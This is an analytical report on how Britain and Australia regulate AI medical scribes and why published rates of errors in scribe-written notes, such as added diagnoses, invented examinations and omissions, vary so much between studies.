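The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, opposes the MHRA's approach. It argues that scribes, which it calls "inference machines", do more than transcribe, because they identify, interpret and prioritise information to select what belongs in a summary. If a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the College finds it hard to see how the software is not supporting that decision.

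The College also objects that similar products may face different rules because of how companies market them. The MHRA's own example, in which advertising turns a scribe into a device, confirms this. The criticism also applies to Australia because the TGA uses nearly the same example, although it gives more weight to what the product does.

The College's remaining worry is about responsibility for inaccurate notes, which it expects to fall more heavily on individual clinicians and hospital trusts if manufacturers do not share it within a device framework. A letter that NHS England and the MHRA sent to health service leaders on the day of the announcement supports this view. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), users must still check the output, and hospital boards must be satisfied that staff understand the product's limitations,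 that someone reviews changes in its functions, and that contracts give them the right to monitor its performance, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

There is still a good case for the MHRA's approach. The College's argument about inference applies too broadly, because any summary involves decisions about what matters. If those decisions were enough to make a product a medical device, one that summarised consultations faithfully and added nothing would need the same regulatory status as one that offered diagnoses. The joint letter says the new guidance reflects a national commission's recommendation for a clear approach in proportion to risk. Officials also want scribes to reduce paperwork and free time for more appointments, and heavier regulation would slow their adoption.

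There is also a practical reason not to treat unintended outputs as changing a product's intended purpose. Any scribe built on a language model will occasionally add something. If one stray diagnosis gave a scribe a new intended purpose, almost every such product would be a medical device, and the distinction between a summariser and a diagnostic tool would disappear.

The old arrangement did not provide much independent scrutiny either. Class I is the lowest risk class, and the MHRA's rules require outside certification only for devices in class IIa and above. Suppliers on the registry had to accept a device manufacturer's duties, but class I status did not require an independent assessor to compare their products' notes with recordings. The College is right that oversight has weakened, but it was already weaker than the phrase "medical device" might suggest.

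The weakest part of the MHRA's position is that it gives companies a reason not to study their scribes' notes. A company that never looks can call added diagnoses unintended in good faith, but would find that hard if it discovered that its scribe adds them regularly. The joint letter asks hospitals to monitor performance, but many will lack the time to compare large numbers of notes with recordings, and they may already have deleted the recordings.

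### A summariser that keeps adding diagnoses

Suppose a company sells a scribe purely as a summariser, with no medical claims and no insights button, but the Assessment regularly contains a diagnosis that nobody mentioned. The last row of the table gives the likely result under each regime, alongside cases that the regulators decide in their own examples.

| Product | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
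| Summarises the consultation and adds nothing | Not a device | Not a device |
| Does the same, but the company advertises it as guiding diagnosis | Device | Device |
| Summarises, with optional insights and a disclaimer | Device | Device |
| Sold only as a summariser, but regularly adds a diagnosis | Probably not a device | Probably a device |

In Britain the company would argue that the diagnoses are unintended outputs. Its labelling, instructions and advertising all describe a summariser, so its case is strong on the wording of the 2002 regulations. The MHRA could reply that the outputs do not "inherently" create a new purpose but may do so in some circumstances. It might point to a design that encourages the diagnoses, such as a template that requires an Assessment even when the doctor gave none, or to users who have come to expect them. The guidance allows the MHRA to make this reply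 but does not commit it to doing so.

The same company would have a weaker argument in Australia. The TGA also starts from the manufacturer's claims, but it then considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and functions. Under its guidance, a scribe that makes clinical recommendations is a device. In 2025 the TGA inferred that products were devices from users' reports of how they behaved, while noting that developers described them as summarising tools. Duffy's description of scribes that "operated as" devices suggests that the TGA still gives weight to behaviour.

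The company could still contest the decision. The TGA's examples concern features that a manufacturer built and told users about, and none deals directly with a model that adds diagnoses against its maker's wishes. Adding a diagnosis to one note in a thousand would presumably be a defect, while adding one to every other note would look like a function. Neither regulator says at what rate a defect becomes a function, so suppliers and hospitals have to judge for themselves.

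Classification would matter a good deal to the company. In Britain, a scribe belongs in class IIa and needs outside certification if its manufacturer intends it to work out how likely a patient is to have a disease, so that clinicians can rely on the answer when choosing treatment. In Australia, the company would have to apply for registration or stop the scribe from adding diagnoses, because unexplained lines in a note would not meet the conditions for exemption. The patient on the phone would have the same note in either country, but the Australian doctor could complain to a regulator about the added diabetes diagnosis, while the British doctor would probably have to take it up with the practice and the supplier.

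American law puts more weight on whether the professional can check the reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional can fall outside the definition of a device, but only if the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation and the developer does not intend them to rely primarily on it. The exclusion does not cover software that analyses medical images or certain signals. A scribe that suggested diabetes separately from the note, and listed the symptoms behind the suggestion, might therefore fall outside American device law, whereas in Australia it would remain a device even if it qualified for exemption. If the scribe only writes "Suspected type 2 diabetes" in the Assessment, the doctor has no reasoning to review and cannot tell from the note that the suspicion came from the software.

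## What do medical scribes add, and how often?

Regulators in Australia and Britain do not specify how many added diagnoses would make a summariser a medical device, and it is also hard to find out how often scribes add them. Most researchers who check scribes' notes count every kind of error, not just additions. The main published figures range from 1.47% of sentences to 45% of products, and because the units differ, both could describe equally reliable software.

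### Errors in 565 notes

*One note in three* gives the most detailed count. In June and August 2026, the researchers put the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians talking to actors, and 45 were simulated visits to American clinics. The researchers wrote the other 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribe A wrote two notes per consultation from different templates, while B and C wrote one each. A and B each missed one consultation, which left 565 notes.

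The researchers used language models to look for errors. One model read every note twelve times, looking for a particular kind of error in each of the first eleven readings and for any other errors in the twelfth. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third decided the cases where they disagreed. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 177 notes (31.3%).

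Most of the findings that survived the panel's review seem to be real. A physician on the team, who did not know the panel's verdicts, upheld 20 of the 21 they checked, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Both also judged the rejected items in their samples to be genuine errors, which suggests that the true error rate is higher than 31.3%. Clinicians may simply be reluctant to dismiss an error that someone has already flagged, but the panel was certainly strict. When the researchers had a model review a sample under a looser standard, it flagged nearly every note.

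The 31.3% of notes with errors includes errors of all kinds. The researchers classed 207 of the 618 findings as wrong output, 181 (29.3%) as additions and 143 as omissions. The rest were misplaced text or did not fit a class. The paper does not give the share of notes that contained an addition. It reports omissions in 15.4% of notes, so about half of the notes with errors had only other kinds of error. The share with an addition cannot be higher than 31.3% under this standard and is probably much lower.

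The 618 findings also overstate the number of separate mistakes, because several searches could find the same one. The researchers grouped them into about 265 distinct errors. This does not affect the 31.3%, because each note with an error counts once, however many errors it has.

Error rates varied between products and between sets of consultations. Scribe A had errors in 21.3% of its notes, B in 40.4% and C in 42.3%. However, A used written transcripts while B and C used audio, so its lower rate does not show that it is the best product. Errors appeared in 43.4% of notes from the British recordings and 28.3% of those from the American visits. For consultations that the researchers wrote, the rates were 18.3% with planted traps and 13.5% without. The traps therefore did not inflate the overall figure, but a different mixture of consultations would have changed it.

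The researchers did the study at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and benefits if buyers conclude that scribes need more checking. However, they used none of Composo's commercial products in the count, and they have published all 618 findings and the instructions they gave the models. They withheld the full notes because some vendors' terms restrict republication, so outsiders can check the findings only against the transcripts.

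### What the scribes made up

Invented names and sexes are the largest group of additions, with 93 findings from 34 consultations. One patient gave his name as John Smith, but the note described "a 32-year-old woman". Another patient's name was inaudible, so the scribe called them "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug.

None of the three products had access to the patient's record, which would normally have supplied these details. The guesses are still informative, because a scribe may fill other gaps in the same way. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B's note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin, a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack. "Allergy status unclear" would have been accurate and would have prompted someone to ask again.

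Another 42 findings were examinations recorded for consultations in which no examination took place. Scribes B and C produced them, across ten consultations. In one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note still included a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

This differs slightly from "Chest clear" in the invented note. The rash did come up in the call, but the scribe added the claim that a clinician had seen it. That could matter to the next doctor, who might rely on a colleague's description of a rash but would want to look for themselves if only the patient had described it. The researchers could not calculate how often this happens in telephone calls because the collection does not reliably label which consultations were remote.

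A smaller group of 13 findings involved measurements. One patient had taken their own temperature at home, but the note listed it among the vital signs as an observed measurement. The note also gave the value as 13.7°C, which is far too low for someone able to take their own temperature. A reviewer would probably notice that number but could easily miss a plausible one.

Scribes B and C also recorded advice that nobody gave, like "Dietary advice given" in line (c) of the invented note. In one consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin. The note recorded this as advice given to the patient during the current visit. This group of 20 findings also includes notes of patients denying symptoms that nobody had asked about. The panel rated only four of them as highly important, which may be too few, since a doctor who reads that a patient already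 knows the risks has less reason to explain them.

Another 28 findings concerned invented or altered details of symptoms. In one note, the scribe wrote that the symptoms were affecting the patient's sleep, which nobody mentioned in the consultation. Details like this are easy to believe and can make a problem look more serious than the patient said it was.

When a note records a plan as a completed action, the researchers class it as wrong output, because the scribe changed something the clinician did say. The effect on a reader can be the same as with an addition. In one case, the patient still had to arrange an electrocardiogram (a heart tracing) with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day, the same error as "Blood test done" in line (e). The group contains 32 findings and includes notes from all three products. In a related group of 14 findings, the notes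 recorded options as decisions. For example, one clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions.

Of the 46 findings in these two groups, 44 were critical on the study's severity scale, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. The true number of such errors is probably higher. The panel rejected more than 95% of the candidates from the search for plans and possibilities written as done or definite, and the researchers consider this count the most likely to be too low.

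The researchers also recalculated their main result, the share of notes with an error, without the errors that a patient's record might have prevented. Leaving out invented identities reduced the share from 31.3% to 27.3%, and also leaving out a group of 44 invented dates reduced it to 24.8%. In one of those 44 cases, the patient said the pain "started yesterday" and the note gave a calendar date. A scribe in a clinic would know the date of the visit and could legitimately work out the day before. The researchers do not offer 24.8% as the expected rate for a scribe with access to records, because a record might not prevent all of these errors and might prevent others.

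The missing records affect the additions more than they affect the overall rate. The paper's five groups of additions contain 196 findings, slightly more than the total of 181 because the researchers classified each group as a whole. Of the 196, 93 are invented identities. Most of the other 103 are examinations, measurements, advice and details of symptoms.

None of the paper's 17 groups of findings is for diagnoses that nobody mentioned. This is weak evidence that the scribes did not add any, because the panel rejected a suspected error if it could defend the text as a reasonable inference. It would probably not have counted "Suspected type 2 diabetes" as an error. Scribe A often left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated, and these omissions form one large group, with 53 findings.

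### Suggested treatments in Ontario

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), an audit by the Auditor General of Ontario, Canada, found unrequested recommendations in notes produced by AI scribes. The audit examines how the province chose 20 approved suppliers of these scribes. During the selection, the procurement agency Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals commented on the resulting notes. The audit team later read those comments but did not test the scribes itself.

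According to the comments, nine of the 20 approved scribes fabricated information and made suggestions about the patient's treatment that were not in the recordings, such as referring the patient for therapy or ordering blood tests. Some notes stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, although nobody had discussed either. "No masses found" is much like "Chest clear", while the mention of anxiety could mislead a later doctor about the patient's mental health.

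The evaluators found errors from all 20 scribes, and some of these errors were not additions. Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health in at least one of the two tests.

Nine out of 20 is 45% of products, but the share of notes with a fabrication may be lower. If each supplier submitted one note per recording, there were 40 notes, and between nine and 18 of them (22.5% to 45%) contained a fabrication. Two recordings are too few to give a reliable rate for any one scribe, and the audit does not distinguish scribes that suggested treatment from scribes that invented findings.

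The test conditions may have made the products look better than they are. Suppliers produced the notes on their own premises or systems, without evaluators watching, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditor pointed out that a supplier could have processed the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

Accuracy was also worth only 20 of the 530 points in the selection, compared with 159 for a supplier's presence in Ontario. The approved scribes scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy. There was no minimum, so a scribe could score zero for accuracy and still be approved. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future AI procurements, but it disagreed with the auditor's view that accuracy, security and controls against bias should carry more weight.

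Defenders of scribes replied that the findings were old and that doctors check the notes. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), the consultant Will Falk said it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, because the industry had known this for several years. He added that better systems had since appeared, that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes, and that the audit examined procurement, not how doctors use scribes now. Paul Forman, a family physician in Ontario, told the magazine that scribes reduce doctors' mental load, but that physicians remain responsible and must check the scribes' work. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, called the inaccuracies "a manageable risk", provided buyers are disciplined and people review the notes.

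Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so nine out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of the current rate. But newer software still records examinations that never happened. *One note in three* found them in a set of notes mostly from August 2026.

The point about review is also correct, but limited. The evaluators judged drafts, so we cannot tell from their comments how many fabrications reached patients' records. OntarioMD, an organisation that supports doctors' use of technology, had issued guidelines telling doctors to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. The auditor recommended adding this confirmation step to the scribes, and Supply Ontario agreed to work with suppliers on whether it was feasible. The audit found that Ontario had not met the think tank's other condition, disciplined buying.

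### How many notes contain an addition?

The best figure for additions alone by scribes in real clinics comes from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis volunteered to try a scribe and assessed 356 of its drafts from their own consultations. They reported hallucinations in 41 drafts, or 11.5%. In answer to separate survey questions, they reported omissions in 64 drafts and, in 33, real information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person.

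These physicians had an advantage over anyone working only from a transcript, because they knew whether they had examined the patient and what they had suspected. But they had no transcript and relied on memory, typically about four hours after the visit. They took a median of 38 seconds to enter an assessment. They probably overlooked some additions, particularly plausible ones.

The survey also defined hallucinations narrowly, as content that was both undiscussed and inaccurate. If the scribe had drafted "Suspected type 2 diabetes" for a doctor who suspected diabetes but never said so, the doctor would have had no reason to report it. The 11.5% is therefore the share of drafts in which a physician noticed an addition and thought it was wrong.

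The physicians rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from zero to five. An incorrect instruction to start taking aspirin for ankle pain received a four, as did an incorrect statement that a patient had diabetes. An unsupported history of osteoporosis received a three. The paper lists its examples by severity, not type, so some of them may be distortions of something that was said rather than additions.

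One draft included advice on substance abuse that the clinician had not discussed, and the physician rated the potential harm as zero. The 41 hallucinations in the paper's totals all have ratings of one or more, so the 11.5% figure apparently excludes this addition. Nine of the 41 had a rating of four or five, which is 2.5% of all the drafts assessed.

Biro found a similar number of additions in a more controlled test. Medical residents and researchers read out the 11 scripts, and the residents then checked the 44 resulting drafts. They found 127 errors, but only ten were additions, three from one product and seven from the other. At most ten of the 44 drafts (23%) therefore contained an addition. The residents had just read the doctor's lines aloud, so they were well placed to notice invented content. But a senior physician had edited the scripts for clarity, which made them easier for the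 scribes than a real conversation.

Other simulations have reported errors in units that are hard to convert into numbers of notes. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, the 2025 study by Anderson and colleagues that also traced transcript errors into notes, played 14 simulated consultations to five products. According to *One note in three*, errors affected 26.3% of the elements in the notes, and 76.3% of the errors were omissions. The rest were entries that were wrong or only partly right. If both percentages describe the same set of errors, additions affected at most about 6% of elements. The true figure must be lower, because the 6% also includes distortions of what people said.

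In an earlier study, Kernberg and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, rather than a commercial scribe, on transcripts and found 23.6 errors per case, 10.5% of which were additions. That is about two and a half additions per note, roughly ten times as many as Biro found. Some of the difference is probably due to the software, but the two teams also looked for errors in different ways.

The lowest figure, hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to write 450 notes from transcripts of simulated primary care consultations, testing 18 set-ups with 25 consultations each. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained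 a hallucination.

The 1.47% rate is per sentence, and the notes averaged 29 sentences. The 191 hallucinations work out at about 0.42 per note, so as many as two notes in five could have contained one, or fewer if some notes had several. GPT-4 may therefore have produced more hallucinations per note than were found in California, although a hospital that compared 1.47% with California's 11.5% might conclude that GPT-4 was much safer.

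Not all of the 191 sentences were additions in the sense used here. Asgari and colleagues called 82 of them fabrications, about one for every five or six notes. Another 56 were negations, which denied something clinically relevant, and most of these would count as wrong output under Biro's scheme. Of the rest, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 speculated about the cause of a condition.

The 1.47% average also includes a set-up that the team rejected, which accounted for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The other set-ups had a lower average rate. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose own product had used the first prompts they tested. They had an interest in showing that the software could be made safe, but the doctors who did the initial checking were volunteers who received £5 per note.

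### Do physicians add things too?

Notes that people write without scribes also contain additions. *One note in three* describes a 2025 comparison by Palm and colleagues, who reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and in 20% of the notes physicians wrote for the same consultations. All of the study's authors had a relationship with the vendor whose scribe they evaluated, so they had no obvious reason to make its product look worse than a physician. This makes the direction of the result more credible.

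The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Palm and colleagues used a single yes-or-no rating for hallucinations, so a note with one doubtful phrase would count the same as one with several invented findings. The 20% for physicians is also suspiciously high. A physician may record something they saw or thought but never said aloud, and a rater could mistake it for a hallucination.

Asgari and colleagues avoided that difficulty in one of their 18 experiments by asking clinicians on their own team to write notes from transcripts. These clinicians had not met the patients, so anything they wrote that was not in the transcript was unsupported. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. However, writing up a stranger's consultation from a transcript is an unusual task, and doctors might make fewer mistakes about patients they have just seen.

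The two comparisons disagree about whether AI scribes add more than people do, and both come from companies with a product to sell. *One note in three* cannot resolve this disagreement because it includes no notes written by clinicians.

Even if physicians and AI scribes added unspoken content at equal rates, the harm would not necessarily be equal. A diagnosis that a physician writes down without saying it aloud is at least the physician's opinion. A study that gives each note a single mark for hallucination counts that diagnosis the same as one an AI scribe added.

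### Diagnoses and recommendations nobody gave

Where an error appears in the note gives some indication of whether it is a diagnosis or a recommendation. Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations they found as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. Major hallucinations were most common in the Plan (21%), followed by the Assessment (10.5%) and the symptoms section (5.2%). These percentages appear to be shares of all the hallucinations, since they add up to less than the 44% that were major.

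An invented sentence in the Plan will often be a recommendation, and one in the Assessment will often be a diagnosis, but location alone cannot confirm this. Many of the errors in the Plan were negations that contradicted what people had said in the consultation. For example, if a doctor asks to see the patient again and the scribe writes "No follow-up needed", the error is serious, but it reverses an instruction rather than adding one.

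The study's closest category to unrequested clinical reasoning is speculation about causes, where the model proposed a cause for a condition without explicit support from the transcript. There were 20 such sentences, about 0.15% of the total. This probably undercounts added diagnoses, because a reviewer could have classed a diagnosis that nobody mentioned as a fabrication instead.

Users have reported that scribes add recommendations in ordinary practice. For example, the cardiologist's draft included advice to continue chemotherapy, and the Californian one included an aspirin prescription for ankle pain. Some user reports to the Australian regulator may also describe unrequested suggestions.

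Such reports cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many notes the users had read without finding anything wrong. They also probably overrepresent surprising additions. A cardiologist will remember a line about chemotherapy, but a doctor who agrees with a sensible added diagnosis has little reason to tell anyone.

The table gives the main figures with the unit behind each one.

| Study | What it counted | Unit | Rate |
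|---|---|---|---|
| *One note in three* | Errors of any kind that survived review | Notes | 31.3%, or 24.8% without invented identities and dates |
| *One note in three* | Additions | Surviving findings | 29.3% |
| Auditor General of Ontario | Fabricated information and suggested treatment | Products, each tested on two recordings | 45% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Content that was undiscussed and inaccurate | Notes | 11.5% |
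| Biro | Additions | Errors | 3 of 66 for one product, 7 of 61 for the other |
| Asgari and colleagues | Hallucinations, including negations | Sentences | 1.47% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Errors of any kind, mostly omissions | Elements of the note | 26.3% |
| Palm and colleagues | Hallucinations | Notes | 31% for AI, 20% for physicians |

None of these figures measures the share of notes containing a diagnosis or recommendation that nobody voiced. The Ontario audit counts suggested treatments together with invented findings, and Asgari and colleagues separate out only speculation about causes. The other studies put guessed names, examinations that never happened and unrequested diagnoses in the same category, if they count such diagnoses as errors at all.

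## Why do the published rates differ so much?

Much of the spread in the published rates comes from how researchers count errors. They choose a unit, such as the sentence or the note, a rule for deciding whether a suspected error is real, and which errors to look for. A search for missing facts will turn up few invented ones. Some scribes also make more errors than others. When the same reviewers checked Biro's two products, omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

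### Sentences, notes and shares of errors

The invented telephone note has five lines. Four of them are errors under the stricter rule, which allows only what the doctor concluded, observed or did. Three of those four are additions: the diabetes, the dietary advice and the clear chest. A reviewer could correctly report that 60% of lines contain an addition, that 75% of errors are additions, or that 100% of notes contain one.

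Converting a rate per sentence into a rate per note requires the length of the notes. The notes that Asgari and colleagues tested averaged 29 sentences, and 1.47% of the sentences contained a hallucination. Suppose every sentence had the same 1.47% chance, whatever the other sentences contained. The chance that a note had at least one hallucination would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35

A rate of 1.47% per sentence could mean that about 35% of notes are affected. Under the same assumption, the share would be 14% for notes of ten sentences and 59% for notes of sixty. If we count only the 82 hallucinations the team classed as fabrications, the share falls to about 17% for notes of 29 sentences.

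In practice, errors cluster. A scribe that guesses the patient's sex wrongly may repeat the mistake throughout the note, and a bad prompt affects every note written with it. Clustering puts the same number of errors in fewer notes, so the true share of notes with an error is probably below 35%. One set-up that Asgari and colleagues rejected produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in only 25 notes. Calculating that set-up separately lowers the estimate to about 31%, and accounting for clustering within the other set-ups would lower it further.

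The 618 findings in *One note in three* are also clustered in 31.3% of the notes, and one note had 18. If the findings had been scattered at random, at an average of 1.09 per note, about two-thirds of the notes would have had at least one. Part of the clustering arises because some errors were counted more than once. The researchers estimated that there were 265 distinct errors, which would affect about 37% of notes if scattered at random, much closer to the actual figure. A second way of grouping the findings gave between 352 and 529 distinct errors, which would imply more clustering than the first estimate.

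Padding can also lower the error rate per sentence. If a supplier doubles the length of its notes by adding harmless standard phrases, the rate halves, but the doctor has to find the same number of errors in twice as much text.

Rates with different units are easy to misjudge. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites one study in which 70% of draft notes had an error, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong 26.3% of key clinical elements. The second result may be worse, even though the percentage is lower. If errors were independent, a note with only four key elements would have a 70% chance of containing at least one error, and most consultations have more than four facts worth recording.

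Omission rates are a rare case where two studies used the same unit. The Californian physicians reported omissions in 18% of notes, and *One note in three* found them in 15.4%. The similarity is mildly reassuring, but it could be a coincidence, because the first figure relies on physicians' memories and the second on language models reading transcripts.

### One model, two instructions

*One note in three* also tested how much its results depended on its review standard, the rule by which a reviewer decides whether a suspected error counts. The test used 115 of the study's notes, about a fifth, and the 1,295 suspected errors in them that had gone to the review panel. The original, strict instruction told each reviewing model to reject a suspected error if it could defensibly do so or if it was unsure. The researchers then gave the same suspected errors to one of the panel's models, Anthropic's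 Claude Opus 5, with a lenient instruction to review each note as someone might informally before signing it, and to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even if it was minor or arguable.

The model, the evidence and the settings stayed the same, and the software would have stopped the run if any other part of the prompt had changed. The table compares the two instructions and also gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the panel's other main reviewer.

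| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 alone | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model deciding splits | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share upheld by almost 70 percentage points, and all 902 changed verdicts went from rejected to upheld. The choice of model mattered less, but GPT-5.5 still flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. If the researchers had used GPT-5.5 alone, they might have reported a rate of about one note in two.

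The instruction also affected how the products compared. The strict panel upheld a share of suspected errors about four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, the share was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped ranks. Scribe A had the lowest share both times.

Some kinds of error depended much more than others on the reviewer's instructions. The panel upheld 4.3% of the sampled complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. A misplaced sentence is usually worth moving, but a reviewer looking for a reason to dismiss the complaint can almost always find one. The same is probably true of added diagnoses. "Suspected type 2 diabetes" is easy to defend as a reasonable inference, so a strict panel would tend to reject the complaint, whereas a reviewer about to sign the note might well want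 the line changed. "Chest clear" after a telephone call would count as an error under either instruction. This pattern is consistent with the Augnito experiment, in which accepting paraphrases and reasonable inferences cut the share of claims flagged from 35.2% to 9.1%.

The paper states that "neither figure is the true rate", since there was no independent answer key. The lenient result of 79.0% may partly reflect Claude Opus 5 agreeing with its own earlier judgements, because it had proposed the suspected errors and already discarded those it considered unimportant. The researchers think a lenient review by GPT-5.5 might have upheld even more, because it was the less strict of the two models under the original instruction, but they did not run one.

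An earlier version of the panel upheld 37.3% of the suspected errors it reviewed, compared with 10.5% for the final version across all the notes. The researchers changed the models, the search and the set of notes between the two versions, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the drop. Still, anyone who saw only the earlier result would have thought scribes were much less reliable.

### Would clinicians settle it?

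The two clinicians who checked samples of the panel's decisions judged all 13 rejected items they saw to be real errors. That puts them closer to the lenient standard, but they saw only 13 of the 1,697 suspected errors that the panel had rated important and still rejected. They also accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in these checks, so they may tend to agree with any flag.

In a separate check, by contrast, the physician on the team reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, agreed with the panel on eight and abstained on two. This is weak support for the panel, because the physician saw only the relevant part of the note for most of these items.

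One vendor has published two very different rates for the same notes. *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes* (Bergman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers one product in 385 simulated consultations across five countries. According to *One note in three*, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. All the authors worked for the vendor, and they deserve credit for publishing both rates when the vendor could have advertised only the lower one.

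The clinicians may have missed real errors, or the automated reviewer may have flagged things that clinicians consider harmless. The two figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Both are plausible, since reviewing physicians have missed most of the errors that researchers planted in notes, and automated reviewers can be very strict about wording.

The two studies suggest that the reported rate depends as much on the task as on who does it. Clinicians who were asked whether a flag was genuine almost always said yes, while clinicians who had to find errors themselves found few. A supplier could therefore describe either number as "clinician-verified".

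Clinicians also disagree with one another. In their other 2026 paper, *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, Bergman and colleagues asked ten outside clinicians whether an automated judge's flags were genuine errors. Fox and colleagues report that the clinicians' agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's verdicts fell within the clinicians' range of disagreement, but this is only modest support for the judge because the range was so wide that many different verdicts would have fallen within it.

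Rating scales do not remove the problem. In *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal*, the scribe vendor Suki describes applying PDQI-9, a common questionnaire for scoring clinical notes, to 84 pairs of notes from four specialties. The raters could not agree on what counted as a hallucination. Suki has an interest in criticising the test, because customers use it to judge products like Suki's, but older evidence supports the criticism. *One note in three* cites a 2017 study in which two ratings of the same 220 emergency department notes had a correlation of 0.07, which is close to none.

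The rates differ partly because clinicians disagree about what a note is for. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a 2026 review by Kerimoğlu, Notermans and colleagues, found that opinions of AI notes depended on clinicians' specialty, how they normally write and what they expect a good note to look like. A psychiatrist who wants a full assessment and a surgeon who wants three lines could reasonably count different errors in the same draft.

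### What the reviewers looked for

Additions made up 4% of errors for one of Biro's products and 11% for the other, compared with 29.3% of the findings in *One note in three*. One possible explanation is that the newer scribes invent more.

| Study | Omission | Addition | Wrong output | Irrelevant or misplaced text | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One note in three* | 23.1% | 29.3% | 33.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% |
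| Biro, first product | 83% | 4% | 6% | 6% | None |
| Biro, second product | 54% | 11% | 10% | 25% | None |
| Kernberg | 86.3% | 10.5% | 3.2% | No such class | None |
| Anderson | 76.3% | Not separated | Not separated | No such class | None |

These are shares of errors, though, and the share of additions falls whenever reviewers find more errors of other kinds. The number of additions per note differs less. Biro's 44 notes had ten, or 0.23 per note. The 565 notes in *One note in three* had 181, or 0.32 per note, and some of those are the same error found twice. The large difference is in omissions. Biro's reviewers counted about two per note, while *One note in three* reports one for every four notes.

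Kernberg and colleagues found about ten times as many additions per note as Biro did, yet the share of additions was almost the same as for Biro's second product.

The earlier teams used methods well suited to finding omissions. Biro's residents had just read the scripts aloud, so they knew what each note should contain. Kernberg's team had two clinical experts score each note against a list of expected facts, and Anderson's team graded notes against a similar list for each case. Such a list makes missing facts easy to count, but an invented allergy is not on it, so a reviewer has to notice it separately.

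The models in *One note in three* flagged 1,284 suspected omissions and 395 suspected fabrications for the panel to review. The panel upheld only 6.1% of the omissions, compared with 24.6% of the fabrications. If it had upheld both at the higher rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

Fabrications are easier to verify than omissions because the reviewer can search the transcript for the fact. For an omission, the reviewer also has to decide whether the note needed the fact, and a panel told to dismiss anything it can will often decide that it didn't. When GPT-5.5 re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, it attributed 26 rejections to the fact being unimportant or not required in that kind of note. In another ten, the fact was elsewhere in the note. Some other researchers would have counted those ten as omissions, because their schemes require a fact to be in a particular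 section.

The test conditions also raised the share of additions. A patient record might have prevented the 93 invented names and sexes in *One note in three*. If the researchers classed all 93 as additions, removing them would reduce additions from 29.3% to roughly 17% of the total.

None of the paper's eleven targeted searches was for diagnoses that nobody had voiced, though the searches for fabricated content and for possibilities written as facts could have found some, as could the open search at the end. The researchers warn that errors nobody looked for are unmeasured, not necessarily absent. They say this about the two kinds they left out, stigmatising language and mistakes in drug and code terminology, but it is also a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of a category for added diagnoses.

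### What a rate must state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but *One note in three* points out that it does not specify how to measure one. A supplier can therefore comply with a number that nobody can compare with a competitor's. To be comparable, a rate needs to come with the following:

- What the researchers counted and what they divided it by. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, from a coalition of American health systems and technology companies, does this for one of its measures. It defines the preference rate as the number of AI summaries that clinicians preferred divided by the number of comparisons, and asks for correctness, completeness and safety separately. A rate per sentence also needs the average length of the notes.
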